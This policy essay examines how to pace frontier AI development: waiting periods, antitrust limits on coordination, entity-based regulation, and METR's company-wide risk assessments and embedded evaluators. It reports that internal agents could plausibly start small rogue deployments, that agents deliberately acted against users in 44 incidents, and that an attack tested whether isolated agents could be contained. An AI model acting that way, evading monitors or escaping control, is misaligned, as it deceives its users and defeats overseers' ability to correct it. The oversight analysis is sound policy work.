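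Anthropic's own version is much shorter. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving future models. That is enough time for METR to rerun its time-horizon test if nothing goes badly wrong, but only half the time the EU's Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. In his hypothetical runaway process of self-improvement, which needs six more generations of Claude, the waits would add a total of 84 days.

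Anthropic also made larger sacrifices. It put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so the company could end them if competitors pulled ahead.

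### Setting a speed limit without a speedometer

Pacing development requires knowing how fast capability is growing, which is one of the hardest facts for outsiders to establish. Even with inside access, METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate plausible for Anthropic. If a law required the company to return to its old rate, it would have to cut its pace by 23% in the low case and 67% in the high one. An agency that chose a cut between the two could impose a needless delay or miss most of the acceleration.

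Regulators could instead limit what drives AI progress. Lawyers at Holland & Knight list three things that companies might agree to restrict: the amount of training compute, the design of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Compute is the easiest to measure, but a fixed cap would slow progress less as algorithms improve. Few regulators have the expertise to judge the design of a training run. Limits on the use of AI in research are easier to state, and access logs could show whether staff had given a new model to a research team.

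Amodei's waiting period is of this last kind. Its main practical advantage is that an inspector does not need to measure capability precisely to check whether 60 days have passed. Someone still has to decide whether a model is "significantly more capable", and, as with updates, they should compare it with the last model that triggered a wait.

The capability thresholds are more demanding because regulators would have to show both that a model had crossed a threshold and that its safeguards had improved enough to match. Measures of alignment are less mature than measures of capability, and developers would have an incentive to test capabilities poorly and safeguards generously. Independent testing would help, but it would bring back the delays that the law was meant to accommodate.

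### Who supported a slowdown

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September essay within a day or so. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, he later explained that pacing did not mean stopping, but that development should go slower than it could because safety cases and monitoring are expensive. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported "deliberate pacing", provided a handful of companies did not end up in control.

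Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered that every company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, so no coordination was needed (TimesLIVE, *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears*, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, said existing liability law should come first. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after the essay and told reporters that whoever wins in AI wins. The government's position has since become less uniform. According to Amodei's sequel, a White House accord on superintelligence recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

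Other critics accept some of the danger but distrust the people warning about it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but points out that the man proposing a slowdown runs the leading company. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI that if their unreleased models were dangerous, they could stop building them. In a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs*, Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent evaluation but opposed limits negotiated by the leading companies.

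A company that follows Sacks's advice and slows down alone may only hand the lead to a rival that takes fewer precautions. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone slowed. Companies can still slow down briefly on their own. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and Anthropic has its six-week delay. Both are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference.

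Some legislators think even that is too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would need the same measurements as a speed limit, because someone would have to determine when a model under development is approaching the banned level.

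### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

On September 18, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and his rivals endorsed it. They also claim that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their central argument, that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

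The relevant statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, which courts apply in two ways. They usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some agreements without this weighing, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output. Holland & Knight's lawyers warn that a safety justification is unlikely to save a pacing pact that a court puts in this second class. A promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would be much safer legally but would also do much less to slow development.

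The plaintiffs first have to prove an agreement existed. Musk's public reply, "Dario is right", expresses an opinion but doesn't commit SpaceXAI to any rate of progress. The executives' shared commitment to outside evaluators does not by itself restrict output. The suit could still deter companies from reaching the more specific agreements that pacing would require. Lawfare has argued that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages cooperation on safety, and that this problem is most severe for a coordinated pause.

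Amodei anticipated the difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work in the first place.

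The officials and Amodei are partly talking about different things. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks, and suggests it as a model for AI safety. Under similar guidance, two developers could warn each other about a jailbreak. The statement does not necessarily cover the agreements that would lengthen the time between releases, which are those about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

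Legislation would avoid most of this. Companies that each obey a statute are not conspiring, and the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. A law would also bind a developer such as Meta that prefers to act independently. For that reason, Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing. He recommends voluntary standards only because laws take time.

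### The lead over China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. If the United States delayed development by a year or two while China continued at full speed, it would lose its whole lead. Amodei therefore proposes slowing development alongside tighter controls on chip exports and protection against the theft and distillation of American models.

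The loss would probably be smaller than simple subtraction would give, because Chinese developers gain part of their speed by learning from American models. ChinaTalk estimates this gain at about seven months. If American developers released less to copy, Chinese developers would slow down too, though how much is uncertain, since they could put more effort into their own methods.

An agreement that included China would settle the matter, but the United States and China have little trust to build it on. The state-run *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. His support for chip controls makes it easy to see the plan that way. The two governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Each side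 could use it to learn that something has gone wrong in the other's laboratories, but verifying a limit on the pace of development would require inspectors with the kind of access that American companies have only begun to grant to evaluators they chose themselves.

### What a delay costs

People also lose the benefits of a useful model while it is delayed. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay would lead to many preventable deaths. Researchers could still use existing models under pacing, so the loss is whatever the delayed models would have added.

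The harm from delay is easier to see in cybersecurity. If a regulator had held back Mythos Preview for 60 days, defenders would have started work two months later on the thousands of flaws it found, while attackers kept using older models. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said of the debate over slowing development that "the genie's out of the bottle", because existing models, including open-weight ones, can already do dangerous things. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but the argument does not depend on Kurtz's opinion.

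A regulator can reduce this drawback by giving defenders early access. The order President Trump signed in June could slightly delay that access, because its voluntary window of up to 30 days comes before even trusted partners receive the model. Anthropic's 14-day wait is more permissive and lets staff use a new model for safety and security work from the start. The exemption is sensible but hard to police. Training an agent to find flaws in the company's own software is security work, but it also makes the agent better at finding flaws in anyone else's. Only someone who can see how staff use the model and what they do with the results can tell whether the company is observing the wait.

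## Regulating the developer instead of the model

Release gates and waiting periods still apply to particular models, so officials have to decide which models they cover. Entity-based regulation instead covers a developer because of some feature of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research, and the developer's duties then concern its activities as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Dean Ball also proposed the voluntary scheme of private verifiers.

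### The case for covering companies

The argument starts from the premise that companies change more slowly than their products. Only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and legislators who know little about AI can follow a firm's spending more easily than a change in its training methods. Events since 2025 support this premise. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but a spending threshold aimed at frontier developers would almost certainly have covered Anthropic.

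Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many risks come from what a company does, regardless of the properties of its models. A developer might guard an important algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to catch such failures, and testing its models would not reveal any of these problems.

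Models can also be dangerous in combination. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has some. Each might pass its own assessment, yet the developer could create a serious risk by letting them work together. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 also illustrates the limits of assessing models alone, because a test of the agents' hacking skill would not have shown whether OpenAI's isolated environment could hold them.

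The last premise concerns when a developer must make disclosures. Under a model-based rule, it makes them when it releases a new model, which raises the dilemma of what counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the developer report at regular intervals instead. It would disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm. The duty would be the same whether the developer called the result a new model, an update or a product feature.

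Regulating the developer only partly solves the problem, because the developer must still judge which gains are "substantial", much as it judges which changes are "material" under the EU's Code of Practice. But a mistake does less harm if the developer has to report regularly, because the omission should last only until the next report is due, whereas under a model-based rule a developer that wrongly dismisses a change may never report it.

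### Banks and drugs

The design comes from American financial regulation, where many institutions' duties depend on features such as their size. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast this with drug regulation. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug already shipped seldom becomes more dangerous because of what the company does next. Drug development is also slow and changes little from year to year, so regulators have time to examine each product individually.

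AI developers are more like banks in this respect, because they run their models as a continuing service. They can weaken a filter or lose control of the weights long after a model has passed its tests. Outsiders also keep finding new attacks, such as hiding instructions in a web page to trick an agent into revealing a user's data.

The contrast between drug and financial regulation is overstated, since drug regulators also inspect factories and require companies to report manufacturing changes, and financial regulators also have rules for particular products. The two systems differ mainly in what triggers the duties and how the regulator organizes its work. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a mix of developer-based and model-based rules, and want to give the model-based ones a smaller role without abolishing them.

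Bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with its losses in dollars, but there is no accepted unit for measuring whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate. Supervisors can also fail to act even when they have good information. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

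### A $1 billion trigger and two objections

In the paper's sample statute, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means work to develop or train advanced general-purpose models on extensive, diverse data. Because planned spending counts, the rules can reach a well-funded newcomer before it has finished its first model. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure only as an illustration. Legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

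Measuring spending also takes some work. A company that uses the same chips for search, advertising and AI research would have to divide their cost among the three. But how it divides the cost matters only near the threshold. A developer that spends $10 billion a year is covered under any reasonable accounting method, whereas small differences in how to count operations can decide whether a compute threshold covers a frontier model.

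One objection is that a developer could split itself into several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick. Banking regulators look for common control, labor law can treat connected businesses as a single employer, and courts sometimes hold owners responsible for a company's debts when they have abused its separate status. Officials would also probably notice if one of the few frontier developers suddenly split up.

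The second objection is much harder to answer. If dangerous capabilities spread, companies far too small to be covered could build models that help people make biological weapons. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, a developer could match a $100 million training run from 2024 for about $3 million in 2026, even without cheaper chips. Research and staff would add to that cost, but the total could still be far below $1 billion.

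Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that regulators would still need to watch the largest developers, whose models will pose new kinds of risk first. A separate entity-based regime could cover smaller firms building dangerous models if their number were manageable, though the two doubt it would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without intensive international coordination. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor massive investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate the remaining risks from developers behind the frontier.

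This is a serious gap, but supervising the largest developers would also help with dangerous abilities that later spread to other developers. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind American ones. A regulator that learned of a dangerous ability when it first appeared at a leading company might have about that long to prepare before others could offer it, and would have longer if it learned of the ability before release.

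### California's mixture of company and model

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, adopts part of the design. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. If a frontier developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

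The reference to affiliates prevents a company from avoiding the heavier duties by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary that sells nothing. The compute test does not mention affiliates and depends on how much computing power "the person" used. Read literally, it could allow two sister companies that each contributed 6×10^25 operations to the same model to argue that neither was a frontier developer, though a court might reject the arrangement. An independent laboratory that had raised billions but earned little revenue would have only the lighter duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it fully, because that trigger is based on what a company spends.

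The law departs most clearly from model-by-model regulation by covering how developers use models internally, even before release. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk of a model circumventing oversight. Every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

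The company still has wide discretion. It can propose another "reasonable schedule" for its summaries, and the law prescribes no tests. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

SB 53 also regulates individual models in two important ways. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a "new" frontier model or a "substantially modified" version, and the developer's own framework explains how it decides which modifications are substantial. The duties on internal use cover only "frontier models", which the law defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic could therefore be covered because of one very large model, while its more efficient Claude models, even those that advanced the frontier, fell outside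 these duties. A fully entity-based rule would cover those models too.

The penalties are light for companies of this size. Late amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that barely qualifies as large. The legislature also stated in the law that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, which may then require more legislation.

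### METR's assessment of four companies

METR has tried assessing whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. METR calls the exercise "entity-based rather than model-specific" and designed it to be repeated periodically, independently of public releases. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

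Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly each company was progressing. METR also ran its own tests, consulted public sources, and wrote a private report for each participant. After the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, it wrote a joint public report, which it published in May.

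METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. It also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Incidents like these can help a regulator notice a problem common to several companies that it might miss by reading one model's test results at a time.

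In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR called periodic assessment of a company "much more promising" for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its public release. Deep access had let METR put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR was describing its own project to its supporters, but the claim is plausible because misaligned agents can do harm inside a company long before they are released.

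The companies' agreements with METR did not let them block the report, but they could redact or anonymize information about themselves. METR mentioned the redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave silently at any point before approving disclosures, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and withdrew.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This tact may have helped bring four competitors into one exercise, but a regulator with a small staff would want comparisons to decide which company to inspect first.

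### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing, staff-like access to a developer. The assessor can follow the developer's work between periodic reports and may notice changes before anyone has written them up. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR this kind of access. It said it wanted evaluators to understand a developer's systems as well as the developer does.

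Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks.

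Only METR has these terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

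METR had recently worked on such terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though the company removed nothing. Anthropic made its heavy cuts to METR's November study under a broader right to redact. The narrower redaction rights announced in October could therefore matter as much as the end of the veto.

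Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI in September. On November 16, the company announced agreements with four assessors. Their tasks and terms, which Mowshowitz sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
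| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers a single training run at first; a broader study of monitoring still depends on an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Lasts six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

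The assessors get unusually close access to OpenAI's work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

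Critics object that employees do not work under such restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, republished by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

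As Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For entity-based regulation, this is the largest omission. Three of the assessments concern models or the tests of models, and Apollo's covers internal use mainly to learn whether models misbehave and whether anyone would notice. Evaluators can work inside a company and still assess it model by model.

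### Capture and workload

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, who may become reluctant to offend them. As recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what assessors could publish, according to sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told reporters that the claim did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over whole reports. By October 8, according to the same article, Anthropic had become more flexible, though it still reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work.

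Financial ties add to the worry about evaluators' independence in some cases. Anthropic pays Accenture as an evaluator and, as Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. METR takes no payment from the companies, but its account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that even an unpaid evaluator can soften its work to protect a relationship.

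There is some evidence against complete capture. METR needs Anthropic's cooperation, yet it published a disagreement with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk. But Anthropic had reported that the models had not crossed its early warning threshold, and METR thought they might plausibly have done so by then.

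Employees can be under pressure too. OpenAI fired three safety researchers closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the company said the reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. SB 53 protects staff responsible for critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, but its list of recipients for protected reports does not include private evaluators.

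Even a fearless assessor can examine only a small part of what a large developer does. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than people at judging evidence, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and says that large banks get whole teams of examiners.

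Anthropic's figures support him. The company's monitors had blocked more than 21,000 decisions by its agents. If METR's six staff divided these equally, each would review about 3,500 before looking for anything the monitors had missed. They would have to sample, and their conclusions would depend on whether they or the company chose the sample.

### Findings that last and findings that expire

Entity-based regulation does not depend on release dates. A regulator that receives a report every three months does not have to wait for a launch or argue about whether a new version counts as a new model. Some findings about a company also stay valid longer than findings about a model. For example, findings about who can copy the weights, or whether the company keeps complete logs of its AI agents' work, may hold for several generations of models.

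But whether those arrangements are good enough depends on the models, because a monitor that reliably catches one agent may miss the next. METR's Frontier Risk Report groups its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means and motive concern what agents can do and what they might attempt, so METR had to test particular models to assess them. Opportunity depends on both the company's safeguards and how capable the agents are that those safeguards have to stop.

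The tests therefore still have the same problems. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the resulting time horizon depended heavily on what METR detected in the runs and how it treated those findings. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the evaluation before METR could publish it.

Assessments of companies can also be late. METR published the Frontier Risk Report about two months after its assessment window closed, and it expected the robustness of possible rogue deployments to increase substantially in the coming months. METR did not publish its judgment on Anthropic's July 15 models until November 5, 113 days later. METR's latest estimate is that frontier time horizons double about every 110 days, so they might have doubled by the time the public could read that judgment.

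Reporting on a fixed schedule also causes delay. If reports are quarterly, a model that staff start using the day after one report may go unreported for three months, and time horizons would grow by nearly 80% in that period. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed duty to report major decisions between scheduled reports would shorten this delay, provided the developer recognizes a major gain when it happens. An embedded assessor might notice the gain sooner and, if the agreement with the company allowed it, could tell a regulator privately before the public report was ready.

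The approach also relies on what companies choose to reveal, and they can still withhold information from elected officials. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's study of the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She gave the same reasons for the redactions as McCandlish had, and accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

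Byrne (2026) replied that reasons against publishing something do not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by December 11. His committee has also called for a regulator with legal powers to require independent verification of safety claims and to pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants these safeguards to apply during development as well as after release.
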